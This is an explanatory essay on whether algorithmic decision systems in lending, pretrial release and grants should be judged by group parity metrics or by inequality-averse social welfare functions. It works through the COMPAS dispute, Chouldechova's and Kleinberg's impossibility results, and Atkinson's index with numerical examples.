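# Should AI decision systems be judged by group parity or by social welfare?

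## What does it mean to judge a decision system by parity or by welfare?

Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and tax offices use statistical predictions to decide who gets a benefit and who bears a burden. A lender predicts which applicants will repay a loan, and a court predicts which defendants police will arrest again before trial. A decision system consists of the predictive model and the rule that turns its predictions into decisions.

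Evaluators can judge a decision system in two broad ways. To judge it by parity, they choose a statistic of the decisions or errors, such as the share of applicants who get a loan, and check that it is equal or nearly equal across groups, such as women and men or black and white applicants. The statistic is called a parity metric, and the groups are called protected groups. To judge the system by welfare, they work out who ends up better or worse off because of the decisions, and by how much, and combine the results into a single judgement about social welfare, with more weight on those who have least.

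Educational testers developed metrics closely related to today's group metrics in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the textbook chapter *Classification*. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, a February 2026 review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, still lists demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity among the most widely used group criteria.

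### From features to a decision

Take a lender. For each applicant it has a set of features X: income, existing debts, payment history. It also has records of past borrowers, and a learning algorithm uses them to estimate how often people with given features repaid. Write M = 1 for an applicant who would repay and M = 0 for one who would not. The model's prediction is then

$$m(X) = P(M = 1 \mid X),$$

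the probability of repayment given the features.

To turn a prediction into a decision, the lender needs a threshold, which it derives from its costs. *Classification* uses the example of a lender for whom a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. Measured in units of the profit on one good loan, lending to someone with repayment probability m earns m − 6(1 − m) on average, which is positive only if m is above 6/7, or about 86%. The lender approves applicants above this threshold (D = 1) and rejects the rest (D = 0). A charity with the same model and more tolerance for losses would set a lower threshold, and so would have a different decision system.

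Pretrial release follows the same steps, except that a judge makes the decision. A risk tool turns a defendant's age, criminal record and questionnaire answers into a score, and a judge looks at the score and either releases the defendant (D = 1) or holds them in jail (D = 0). M = 1 means the defendant would not be arrested again.

The quantity M is what the economist Maximilian Kasy calls merit: whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. The word carries no praise. In Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, it covers repayment, a worker's contribution to profits and a student's future grades. Merit is separate from the outcome Y, which is what the person on the other side of the desk cares about. For the applicant that might be income or housing a few years on; for the defendant, days in jail and whether there is still a job afterwards. Each person has two potential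 outcomes, Y¹ if selected and Y⁰ if not, and the decision settles which of them becomes real:

$$Y = D \cdot Y^1 + (1 - D) \cdot Y^0.$$

(The notation is Kasy's. Most computer scientists write Y for merit, which causes no end of confusion when reading the two literatures side by side.)

Two applicants can have the same merit but very different stakes. Suppose both would repay with probability 80%, so the lender above treats them identically and turns both down, although one wanted to refinance an old debt at a slightly better rate and the other needed a car to get to work. Selection can also hurt the person selected. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) models a case where some people who get a mortgage cannot keep up the payments and face eviction, which leaves them worse off than if they had been refused.

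Neither quantity can be fully observed after the decision. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, and nobody observes both Y¹ and Y⁰ for the same person. This matters for both parity and welfare, because some parity metrics depend on how many rejected people were qualified.

### Three parity metrics

Hiding race or sex from a model mostly fails to make it fair, because many features correlate a little with group membership and a model with enough of them can reconstruct it. *Classification* gives the example of inferring gender from browsing history, even though any single website visit reveals little. So researchers examine the system's outputs. Let A = 0 and A = 1 mark the members of two groups, and let M = 1 mark people who are qualified. A group's base rate, P(M = 1 | A), is the share of its members who are qualified.

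Demographic parity holds when the system selects the same share of each group:

$$P(D = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(D = 1 \mid A = 1).$$

Demographic parity rests on the idea that all groups have an equal claim to whatever the system hands out, so each should get it in proportion to its numbers. The formula leaves out merit. People who think measured merit is a product of past injustice will see that as a strength. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) see it as a serious flaw, for two reasons. A lender could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still satisfy parity by approving the same percentage of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor, which would select exactly the people who go on to repay.

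Equalized odds, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed instead, holds when qualified people have the same chance of selection in each group, and unqualified people do too:

$$P(D = 1 \mid M = m, A = 0) = P(D = 1 \mid M = m, A = 1), \quad m = 0, 1.$$

The idea behind equalized odds is that people who are alike in merit should face the same odds, whatever their group. Equal opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues define it, requires this only for qualified people, so those who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting it in every group. Equalized odds also gives lenders a reason to collect better data. Suppose a lender's data predict repayment well for one group and badly for another. The lender cannot stay more accurate for the first group and let the second absorb the mistakes. It has to settle for an error rate it can reach in both, so poor prediction for a minority costs it money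 in both groups.

When base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates in the two groups, so enforcing equalized odds makes the predictions worse for someone. Defenders answer that the gap in error rates still shows which group is harmed more by the system's mistakes, and that it is often a group that has been harmed before.

Predictive parity turns the condition around. It holds when the same share of those selected turns out to be qualified in each group:

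$$P(M = 1 \mid D = 1, A = 0) = P(M = 1 \mid D = 1, A = 1).$$

The idea is that a decision should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Calibration, a closely related property, applies to the scores themselves. In every group, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 should be qualified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Hedden holds that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness strictly requires, because using a score with different evidential weight for different groups amounts to treating people differently because of their group. Calibration also matters in practice, because if a score of 7 signals more risk in one group than in another, a judge who knows this has good reason to read the score differently depending on the defendant's race.

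Calibrated scores can still violate predictive parity, because the people above a threshold may have a different mix of scores in each group. An ordinary learning algorithm with no fairness constraint will usually produce roughly calibrated scores if its features let it detect group membership, so requiring calibration changes current practice rather little.

### Why the metrics conflict

A small example shows why it is hard to meet all of these conditions at once, though each sounds reasonable. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 qualified in the first and 20 in the second, and a system selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified applicants in each group.

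| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Unqualified and selected | 10 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of the selected who are qualified | 80% | 50% |

The example satisfies equalized odds by construction, since the error rate is 20% in both groups. It fails demographic parity, because the system selects 32% of Group 1 and 50% of the other group. It also fails predictive parity, because 50% of those selected from Group 1 are qualified, compared with 80% from the other group. The example assumes no prejudice. Both gaps arise because a larger share of Group 1's applicants are unqualified.

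Restoring predictive parity while still selecting 16 of Group 1's 20 qualified members violates equalized odds. For those 16 to make up 80% of the group's selections, the system can select only four of the group's 80 unqualified applicants, or 5%. An unqualified applicant in Group 0 is then four times as likely to be selected as one in Group 1. Restoring demographic parity means selecting 50 people in Group 1. Even if the system selected all 20 qualified members, the other 30 would be unqualified, so only 40% of those selected would be qualified.

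Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, boils the first conflict down to one equation. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of the selected who are qualified, FPR (false positive rate) the share of the unqualified whom the system selects, and FNR (false negative rate) the share of the qualified whom it misses. In a group of one unit, the system correctly selects p(1 − FNR) people and wrongly selects (1 − p)FPR. The ratio of wrong to right selections is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

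$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1 - FNR).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different p, their FPRs must differ. With PPV = 0.8 and FNR = 0.2, the formula gives an FPR of 5% when p = 0.2, as in the example, and 20% when p = 0.5.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a parallel result for scores. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score for qualified people in both groups, and the same average score for unqualified people in both groups. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. With equal base rates, even giving everyone the same score meets the conditions. With perfect prediction, the features determine every outcome and all scores are 0 or 1. A score can approximately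 meet the conditions only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. The theorem makes no assumption about how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's intuitive estimates as much as to software.

Yes-or-no decisions allow one further exception. A system can satisfy equalized odds and predictive parity together if it does not select even one unqualified person and misses the same share of qualified people in each group.

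Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates when groups have different base rates. A group's selection rate is (1 − FNR)p + FPR(1 − p), where p is its base rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates can match only when 1 − FNR equals FPR. The system then selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. *Classification* applies different decision rules to US credit scores from 2003 for about 174,000 people and finds that a rule with equal acceptance rates gives black applicants a false positive rate more than three times that of Asian applicants.

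Scholars dispute how much this proves. Kleinberg and his co-authors did not recommend which condition to drop. Green and Hu, critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think that to conclude from conflicting statistics that fairness is impossible is "mistaking the map for the territory."

### The COMPAS dispute

The theorems grew out of an existing argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The tool, made by Northpointe (now equivant), does not take race as an input. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation that concluded COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

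The data came from Broward County, Florida, where officials used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request, matched them to court and jail records, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a score of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high, as a prediction that the person would reoffend. Being selected here means being marked as risky, which is a burden, and a false positive is a person whom the tool marked wrongly.

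| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but rated medium or high risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| New arrest, but rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rated medium or high risk, and had a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica based its criticism on the top two rows. Among people who were not arrested again, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated medium or high risk. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low risk. These differences violate equalized odds. Northpointe reanalyzed ProPublica's data and rejected the criticism in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*. It pointed to the bottom row, where a medium or high rating meant about the same chance of a new arrest for either race. This is predictive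 parity, and it very nearly holds.

Both sides had their arithmetic right. The base rates in the table are 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and Chouldechova's equation can show how much of the gap in false positive rates the company could have avoided. If white defendants had the same predictive value (63%) and miss rate (28%) as black defendants but kept their base rate of 39%, their false positive rate would be 27%. A version of COMPAS with exact predictive parity, and equal success at spotting future arrests, would therefore still have had false positive rates of 45% for black defendants and 27% for white defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a higher one. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later found a flaw in the dataset that inflated the reoffending rate, but it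 barely changed the error rates.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, although it mentioned the controversy. That October Corbett-Davies et al. (2016) wrote in the *Washington Post* that the technical dispute rested on an ethical question about what fairness means for such a tool. ProPublica eventually reported on the mathematics too, in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. Chen and colleagues call the outcome of the dispute a stalemate and attribute it to the lack of any further grounds for preferring one metric to the other.

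### Judging by consequences

The COMPAS table counts labels and doesn't show what happened to the defendants. If the county had used high scores to offer people drug treatment or help with housing, the same false positive rates of 45% and 23% would mean that black defendants more often received help they did not strictly need, and few people would call that an injustice to them. Chouldechova connects labels to their effects on defendants by imagining a rule that gives every high-risk defendant a long penalty and everyone else a short one. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, the expected gap in penalty between black and white defendants is then the difference between the long and short penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With penalties 60 days apart and ProPublica's error rates, the gap is about 13 days on average.

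To judge a system by welfare, an evaluator first decides whose lives count and how to measure how well each is going, in income, health, liberty or some mixture. This gives an outcome Y for every person. The evaluator then makes a causal estimate of how those outcomes would be distributed under the system and under each alternative, including no system at all. A social welfare function turns each distribution into a single score, and the evaluator prefers the option with the highest score. The function's degree of inequality aversion, ε, sets how strongly it favours the worse off. At ε = 0, a gain of a given size counts the same whoever receives it, and as ε grows, gains to people near the bottom count for more. The procedure need not use group membership, though a group that is worse off on average will tend to get priority because its members are worse off.

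Kasy, building on earlier work with Rediet Abebe, is the most direct advocate of the welfare standard. He objects that most parity metrics, by conditioning on merit, build in the decision-maker's interests and leave out those of the people affected. Chen, Hooker and Leben are more tentative. They ask whether maximising welfare would ever lead to one of the parity metrics, which might give a principled reason for choosing it, and find that it sometimes does and often does not. The advocates of parity disagree with each other. Hardt, Price and Srebro defend equalized odds against demographic parity, while Northpointe and Hedden defend criteria on which a score means the same thing for everyone. But they all believe that a system can wrong people through how it treats one group relative to another, and that we should look for this in its decisions and errors, without waiting to find out how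 people's lives turn out.

Parity has the advantage of being easier to measure. ProPublica could compute its table from public records, whereas evaluating the same system by welfare would have required knowing how a night in the Broward County jail affects a person's job, and how to weigh that against a crime the night prevented. So the choice between the standards depends partly on what information is worth collecting. It is also a moral choice, because the standards can conflict. A system may equalise error rates and leave the poorest people in both groups worse off, or raise the welfare of a disadvantaged group while failing every parity test. Which standard should others use to judge a system that a lender, court or tax office already runs?

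## How does a welfare function with inequality aversion score a system?

Suppose a city can give grants to two of four applicants. Two applicants are in group P and have resources of 10 and 20, in thousands of dollars a year. The other two are in group N and have 20 and 40. Under rule X, the better-off member of each group gets a grant worth 10. Under rule Y, both members of group P get a grant, but each grant is worth only 6 because the scheme costs more to run.

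| | P, poorer | P, better off | N, poorer | N, better off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grants | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 90 |
| Rule X | 10 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 110 |
| Rule Y | 16 | 26 | 20 | 40 | 102 |

Rule X meets demographic parity exactly, since one of the two members of each group gets a grant. Rule Y is as far from parity as a rule can be, because everyone in P gets a grant and nobody in N does. X also adds more in total, 20 against 12. But it does nothing for the poorest applicant, and it leaves the average member of P 15 behind the average member of N, the same gap as before. Y cuts the gap to 9. An evaluator who judges by welfare has to decide whether the 8 extra units under X make up for how X distributes its gains.

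### From lost welfare to Atkinson's index

The usual method for scoring a system with an inequality-averse welfare function comes from the measurement of income inequality. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, the British economist Dalton (1920) objected to unequal incomes because they reduce total welfare. He assumed that everyone turns income into welfare in the same way, that an extra pound adds less welfare the more a person already has, and that the welfare of different people can be added up. For a given total income, welfare is then highest when everyone has the same income, and the shortfall from that maximum measures inequality.

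One problem is that the size of the shortfall depends on the scale for welfare. If welfare is the logarithm of income, as in one of Dalton's examples, total welfare under rule X is 4.9% below what an equal split would give. Measuring the same resources in tens of dollars instead of thousands reduces the loss to 2.0%, though nobody is better or worse off. Schwartz and Winship explain in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality* that Dalton's measure needs a welfare scale with a true zero. It is far from clear that anyone can supply one.

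The British economist Anthony Atkinson avoided this problem in 1970 by measuring the loss in units of income. The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently proposed similar ideas, as Aaberge and sixteen co-authors (2017) note in a tribute to Atkinson. Atkinson's method has three steps.

First, choose a social welfare function. Atkinson's is

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{y_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}}{1-\varepsilon} \quad (\varepsilon \neq 1), \qquad W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln y_i \quad (\varepsilon = 1),$$

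where y is a person's outcome and n the number of people. Economists call this form isoelastic, because a 1% rise in someone's outcome always lowers the value of a further unit to them by about ε%, whether they are rich or poor.

Second, find the equally distributed equivalent, the level ξ that would give the same W if everyone had it. Setting the welfare of (ξ, …, ξ) equal to the welfare of the actual distribution and solving gives

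$$\xi = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i^{\,1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)},$$

or the geometric mean when ε = 1.

Third, compare ξ with the ordinary mean ȳ. The Atkinson index is

$$A = 1 - \frac{\xi}{\bar{y}}.$$

For rule X at ε = 0.5, the exponent 1 − ε is one half, so we average the square roots of the outcomes and square the result. The square roots of 10, 30, 20 and 50 average 5.05, and the square of that is 25.5. The mean outcome is 27.5, so A is 7.4%. Under this welfare function, the four applicants could give up 7.4% of their combined resources without any loss of welfare if they shared the rest equally.

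To choose between decision systems, we compare their values of ξ. Rearranging the last formula gives ξ = ȳ(1 − A), the mean reduced for inequality. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, interprets this as a trade-off between a higher average and a more equal distribution. If A rises from 0.25 to 0.30, the mean has to rise by about 7% to keep welfare unchanged.

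### What ε does to the ranking

These are the equally distributed equivalents for the grant scheme:

| ε | No grants | Rule X | Rule Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.5 | 21.2 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| 1 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| → ∞ | 10 | 10 | 16 |

At ε = 0 the equivalent is the mean, so the rule with the larger sum scores higher. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that ordinary machine learning already works this way. A model that maximises accuracy maximises an unweighted average in which each person's utility is 1 if the prediction about them is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This average is a welfare function, though an odd one, and whoever trains the model adopts it, even if unintentionally.

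At ε = 1, equal percentage gains count equally. X raises one person's resources by 50% and another's by 25%, while Y raises one person's by 60% and another's by 30%, so Y scores higher even though it hands out less. Dalton thought the logarithm lets welfare grow too fast at high incomes. He suggested the formula c − 1/y, which levels off and ranks distributions exactly as Atkinson's function does at ε = 2.

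As ε goes to infinity, the exponent 1 − ε becomes a large negative number and the smallest outcome dominates the sum, so the score depends only on the worst-off person. X then scores no better than giving no grants, because the person with 10 still has 10.

A small gain to someone at level y adds to W in proportion to that person's welfare weight, y raised to the power −ε. An extra dollar for the applicant with 10 counts twice as much as one for the applicant with 40 when ε is 0.5, four times as much when ε is 1, and sixteen times as much when ε is 2. To make these numbers concrete, Atkinson suggested imagining a leaky bucket that carries money from a richer person to a poorer one. If the richer person has twice as much as the poorer, Creedy calculates, an evaluator with ε = 1 would accept a leak of up to 50 cents per dollar, and one with ε = 0.2 would accept only 13 cents. How large ε should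 be is a moral question on which people disagree.

In the grant scheme the two rules tie near ε = 0.77. We can tell that they must tie at some ε without computing any equivalents, by adding up resources from the poorest person upward. The poorest person has 10 under X and 16 under Y, the poorest two have 30 and 36 between them, and the poorest three have 60 and 62, so Y leads up to this point. Adding the richest person puts X ahead, with 110 against 102. If Y had stayed ahead to the end, it would have scored higher at every ε.

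Real distributions cross like this all the time. Schwartz and Winship took Simon Kuznets's figures on incomes in twelve countries around 1950 and compared the share of total income that went to the poorest fifth, the poorest two fifths and so on. In 50 of the 66 pairs of countries, neither was ahead all the way up. India and the United States are a good example. The poorest fifth got 7.8% of income in India and only 4.8% in the United States, but the richest twentieth got 33.5% in India against 20.4%. At ε = 1 the Atkinson index was 0.24 for the United States and 0.30 for India. At ε = 2 it was 0.42 for the United States and 0.40 for India, with the switch at about 1.75. (This compares shares only. It leaves aside how much richer the United States was.)

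Any ε above zero satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle of transfers, which requires the score to rise when a richer person transfers an amount to a poorer one that is too small to make them swap places. Under rule Y, moving 5 from the person with 40 to the person with 16 leaves the mean at 25.5 and raises the equivalent at ε = 1 from 24.0 to 24.9. At ε = 0 the same transfer leaves the score unchanged. Dalton used the principle to reject some measures of inequality. The average distance of incomes from the mean fails because it would not change if people just below the mean were taxed to pay for pensions for the poor. Not everyone accepts the principle in every case. Creedy mentions a transfer from the richest person to the second richest, which puts the second richest further ahead of everyone else.

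The formula needs positive outcomes, and once ε reaches 1, a single person at zero brings the equivalent for the whole population down to zero. The result also depends on what the evaluator leaves out. Suppose each of the four applicants also has 100 units of something the city did not count, such as public housing and health care. With those included, X scores higher at ε = 1, by 126.7 to 125.2. The gaps between people are now small relative to what they have, so there is less reason to give up total resources to narrow them.

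Engineers know the same family as alpha fairness, with α in place of ε. According to Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization*, the version with α = 1, called proportional fairness, is widely used in telecommunications and coincides with John Nash's solution to the problem of how two bargainers should split a gain. They think the family is a reasonable choice for mortgage decisions too, but because each applicant either gets the loan or doesn't, the best allocation is hard to compute for more than a few hundred applicants at once. They also suggest that a bank could always deal with a perceived bias against minorities by raising α, but this helps a minority only if its members are among the worse off.

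### Why this formula and not another

Plenty of formulas would give weight to the poor, and one wants a reason to use this one. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, who brought the family into machine learning, take theirs from a set of axioms that economists worked out in the decades after the Second World War:

1. **Monotonicity.** If everyone is better off under one distribution than under another, it gets the higher score.
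2. **Symmetry.** The score depends on the levels people reach, and not on who reaches them. Let the members of P and N trade places and it stays the same.
3. **Independence of unconcerned people.** Someone whose outcome is the same either way has no effect on the ranking.
4. **Independence of common scale.** Multiplying everyone's outcome by the same number leaves the ranking as it was, so it makes no difference whether one counts in dollars or in euros.

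Any continuous function that satisfies the first three must be a sum, over people, of some function of each person's outcome. Adding the axiom about scale leaves only powers and the logarithm, which is Atkinson's family, with ε free to take any value below 1, at 1 or above it. The transfer principle then excludes zero and negative values. (Heidari and colleagues write α for 1 − ε, and concentrate on ε between 0 and 1.)

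So someone who dislikes the formula has to give up an axiom. Symmetry is an obvious candidate for anyone who thinks that a wronged group has a special claim. Independence of unconcerned people is also open to dispute, and the grant scheme shows its effect. The poorer member of N has 20 under both rules. Raising that figure to 100 under both would not change the ranking by Atkinson's function at any ε, because the person would still add the same amount to both sums.

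Under the welfare function behind the Gini coefficient, the most common inequality statistic in public debate, the bystander's income can change which rule wins. Creedy describes this function as a sum of incomes weighted by rank, in which the richest of four people gets a weight of 1 and the poorest a weight of 4. With the bystander at 20, rule Y beats rule X by 216 to 210. With the bystander at 100, X wins by 330 to 322. The grants are the same in both cases, but raising the bystander's income changes the rank, and so the weight, of some of the other three people. Letting the bystander matter may be reasonable if people care about their rank in society, but otherwise it looks like a defect.

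Chen and Hooker discuss a function that drops the axiom about scale, and gains something in return:

$$W_\Delta = (n-1)\Delta + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{y_i - \Delta,\; y_{\min}\}.$$

Here y_min is the lowest outcome, and Δ is a distance that the evaluator picks. Anyone within Δ of the lowest outcome counts as disadvantaged and enters the sum as if they had that lowest outcome. At Δ = 0 the function is the plain sum, and at a very large Δ only the worst off matter, so Δ, like ε, controls the degree of inequality aversion. In the grant scheme, the ranking flips from X to Y at Δ = 12. A loan officer could probably explain what it means to treat people within 12,000 dollars of the poorest as disadvantaged, but most could not explain an exponent of 0.77. However, Δ is a fixed sum of money, so the evaluator has to adjust it for inflation, and changes in the outcome of a disadvantaged person who is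 not the very poorest may not affect the score.

### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Heidari and colleagues also interpret the formula using the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance. Rawls proposed that the fair choice between social arrangements is the one we would make without knowing which position in society would be ours. Heidari and colleagues ask the designer of a decision system to imagine being one of the people it will judge, without knowing which one, and then to pick the system that looks best.

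Put that way, a distribution of outcomes is a lottery. Rule X gives a one-in-four chance each of 10, 20, 30 and 50. A risk-averse person would trade this lottery for a certain amount below its average. If their utility function is the logarithm, they would accept as little as 23.4, which is the equally distributed equivalent at ε = 1. The arithmetic is the same, with ε now measuring aversion to risk. Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, remark that research on measuring inequality and research on measuring risk have been closely linked since Atkinson's article.

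Rawls used the thought experiment to argue for the difference principle, which accepts inequalities only so far as they improve the position of the worst off. This corresponds to ε going to infinity. Calculating expected utility with known odds is closer to the approach of the economist John Harsanyi, whose papers from the 1950s Heidari and colleagues also cite.

The argument also has a gap, because how much risk someone would take with their own income is a different question from how much inequality they would accept between other people. A person might gamble on an acting career and still oppose a policy that enriches some at the expense of others. Heidari and colleagues mention experiments that try to measure the two attitudes separately. The veil gives a vivid reason for being averse to inequality, but the evaluator can't automatically get ε from a measurement of people's appetite for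 risk.

### When an inequality index misleads

Skipping the welfare function and picking the system with the lowest Atkinson index is a mistake, as Heidari and colleagues show with four imaginary models. Each model gives a benefit, such as a predicted salary, to each of five people. The table takes the benefits from their paper and adds the index and the equivalent at ε = 0.5.

| Model | Benefits | Mean | Atkinson index | Equally distributed equivalent |
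|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.80 | 2.3% | 0.78 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.8% | 0.99 |

A and B hand out the same total, and so do C and D. Within each pair, the equal distribution ranks better on both the index and the welfare function. At any given ε, the two measures always rank distributions with equal means the same way, because ξ is the mean times one minus the index.

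The index is zero for A but not for D, so A scores better on it. But four of the five people are better off under D, by between 0.1 and 0.5, and the fifth loses only 0.02. The welfare function ranks D well above A, and D stays ahead for any ε below 60, which is far more aversion to inequality than anyone is likely to defend. Everyone is also better off under C than under A, yet both have an index of zero, so the index gives no reason to choose C. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. Someone who cared only about equality would not object to making the better off worse off, even if it helped nobody.

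The same problem arises in the grant scheme. At ε = 1 the index is 11% with no grants, 15% under rule X and 6% under rule Y. An auditor who judged by the index would prefer no grants to rule X, although X makes two people better off and nobody worse off. Rosenfeld and Xu make a similar objection to fairness constraints in general, arguing that they can make benefits equal but cannot express how much benefit there is.

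Heidari and colleagues tried their measure on the COMPAS data published by ProPublica. They trained five kinds of model to predict rearrest. A defendant whom the model wrongly marked as risky got a benefit of 0, one with a correct prediction got 1, and one wrongly marked as safe got 1.5. The average benefit was between 0.89 and 0.97 for all five models. As one would expect with averages that close, welfare at ε = 0.2 ranked the models in the same order as the Atkinson index.

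They then trained models to be as accurate as possible while keeping welfare above a set floor. As they raised the floor, accuracy fell, and the gaps between racial groups in false positive and false negative rates shrank, eventually to nothing. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the models closed the gaps by giving nearly everyone the favourable prediction, and identical predictions produce identical error rates across groups. The welfare measure alone is highest when every defendant gets a low-risk rating, so only the accuracy objective keeps the models from rating everyone low-risk.

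Two features of the set-up explain this. First, it counted benefits to defendants alone, so a crime that a released defendant committed against somebody else did not lower the score. An evaluator could fix that by also counting the outcomes of victims, or of the bank in the case of loans. Second, it defined the benefit as the difference between the prediction a defendant got and the one they deserved according to the rearrest record. This benefit is based on merit and is not an outcome, so Kasy's objection to parity metrics applies in part to this welfare measure too, and the calculation with ε does not reveal the problem.

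### Two reasons to give the badly off more weight

So far ε has been a single number that makes a dollar count for more when it goes to someone worse off. There are two separate reasons why that dollar might count for more, and either can hold without the other.

One reason for inequality aversion is that money matters less to people who have a lot of it. An extra thousand dollars can keep a poor family in its home, while a rich family may hardly notice it. A strict utilitarian, who wants only the largest total well-being, can give this reason, as Dalton did. It is a claim about how money affects people's lives, so evidence can support or undermine it.

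The other reason is that society should give priority to the badly off, even when others would gain just as much well-being. Philosophers call this prioritarianism. Creedy has something similar in mind when insisting that Atkinson's function expresses the values of an imaginary judge of the distribution, not a sum of people's utilities, which makes the name "social welfare function" a little misleading. We can't learn from household budgets whether the judge's values are right. Utilitarians will object that giving priority to the badly off sometimes lowers total well-being. Prioritarians answer that the loss is worth accepting if the gain goes to someone whose life is going badly.

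Chen and Hooker's mortgage example separates individual utility from social welfare. Each applicant's utility function can already reflect that a loan dollar is worth more to someone with little, and it averages over repayment and default, weighted by their probabilities. The social welfare function then combines those utilities, and it can favour disadvantaged applicants even when they are somewhat more likely to default.

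In symbols, let u(y) be the well-being that a person gets from resources y, and let the social score be the sum of G(u(y)), where G is the priority function. An extra dollar for that person then adds

$$G'(u(y)) \cdot u'(y)$$

to the score. The factor u′ captures how useful the dollar is to the person, and G′ captures how much society values the extra well-being. Suppose well-being is the square root of resources. With no priority at all, this is Atkinson's function at ε = 0.5, and rule X wins. Now let G be a square root too. The score becomes a sum of fourth roots, which is ε = 0.75, and X is still ahead by a hair. A slightly stronger priority would tip the verdict to Y. Two evaluators could therefore agree completely on what money does for people and still disagree about the grants.

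In this special case the two sources of curvature combine symmetrically. If the utility function alone would give an inequality aversion of ρ, and the priority function applied to well-being has an inequality aversion of η, both below 1, then 1 − ε = (1 − ρ)(1 − η). Kaplow (2003) argues in *Concavity of Utility, Concavity of Welfare, and Redistribution of Income* that economists have been wrong to assume this symmetry, because the falling usefulness of money affects the case for redistribution directly, while the effect of priority is subtler and sometimes small.

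A calculation shows how that can happen. Let well-being be the logarithm of resources in dollars, and compare the applicant with 10,000 and the applicant with 40,000. A dollar is four times as useful to the poorer one. But their levels of well-being are 9.2 and 10.6, which are not far apart, so a priority function with η = 1 multiplies the advantage by only 1.15. Because money does so little for people who already have it, the rich are not all that much better off in well-being, and priority has little inequality left to work on. (The figure depends on where one sets the zero. If well-being is zero at 1,000 dollars and not at one dollar, priority multiplies the advantage by 1.6.)

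The distinction affects how one should score a real system, because outcomes are not always measured in money. If a hospital measures the effect of its triage system in years of healthy life, the argument that money matters less to the rich doesn't obviously apply, and an evaluator who still sets ε above zero is relying mostly on priority for the worse off. If a city has already converted grants into estimated well-being and then applies an ε taken from studies of how useful money is, it counts money's lower value to the rich twice.

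## Whose interests do the parity metrics express?

A company uses an algorithm to predict which employees will add most to its profits, so that it can promote them. The algorithm picks Emily and Greg, who are white, over Lakisha and Jamal, who are black. An audit finds that it passed over Lakisha and Jamal because it predicted from past data that Lakisha was more likely than her colleagues to have children and that Jamal was more likely to have elderly relatives to care for, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system does not discriminate, because it maximises profit as the company intended.

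A university admits students according to the grades it expects them to get. Minority students are underrepresented, so it sets different cut-offs for different groups to partly correct this. John, a white applicant, complains about his rejection. An auditor concludes that the system is biased because it treats applicants with the same predicted grades differently.

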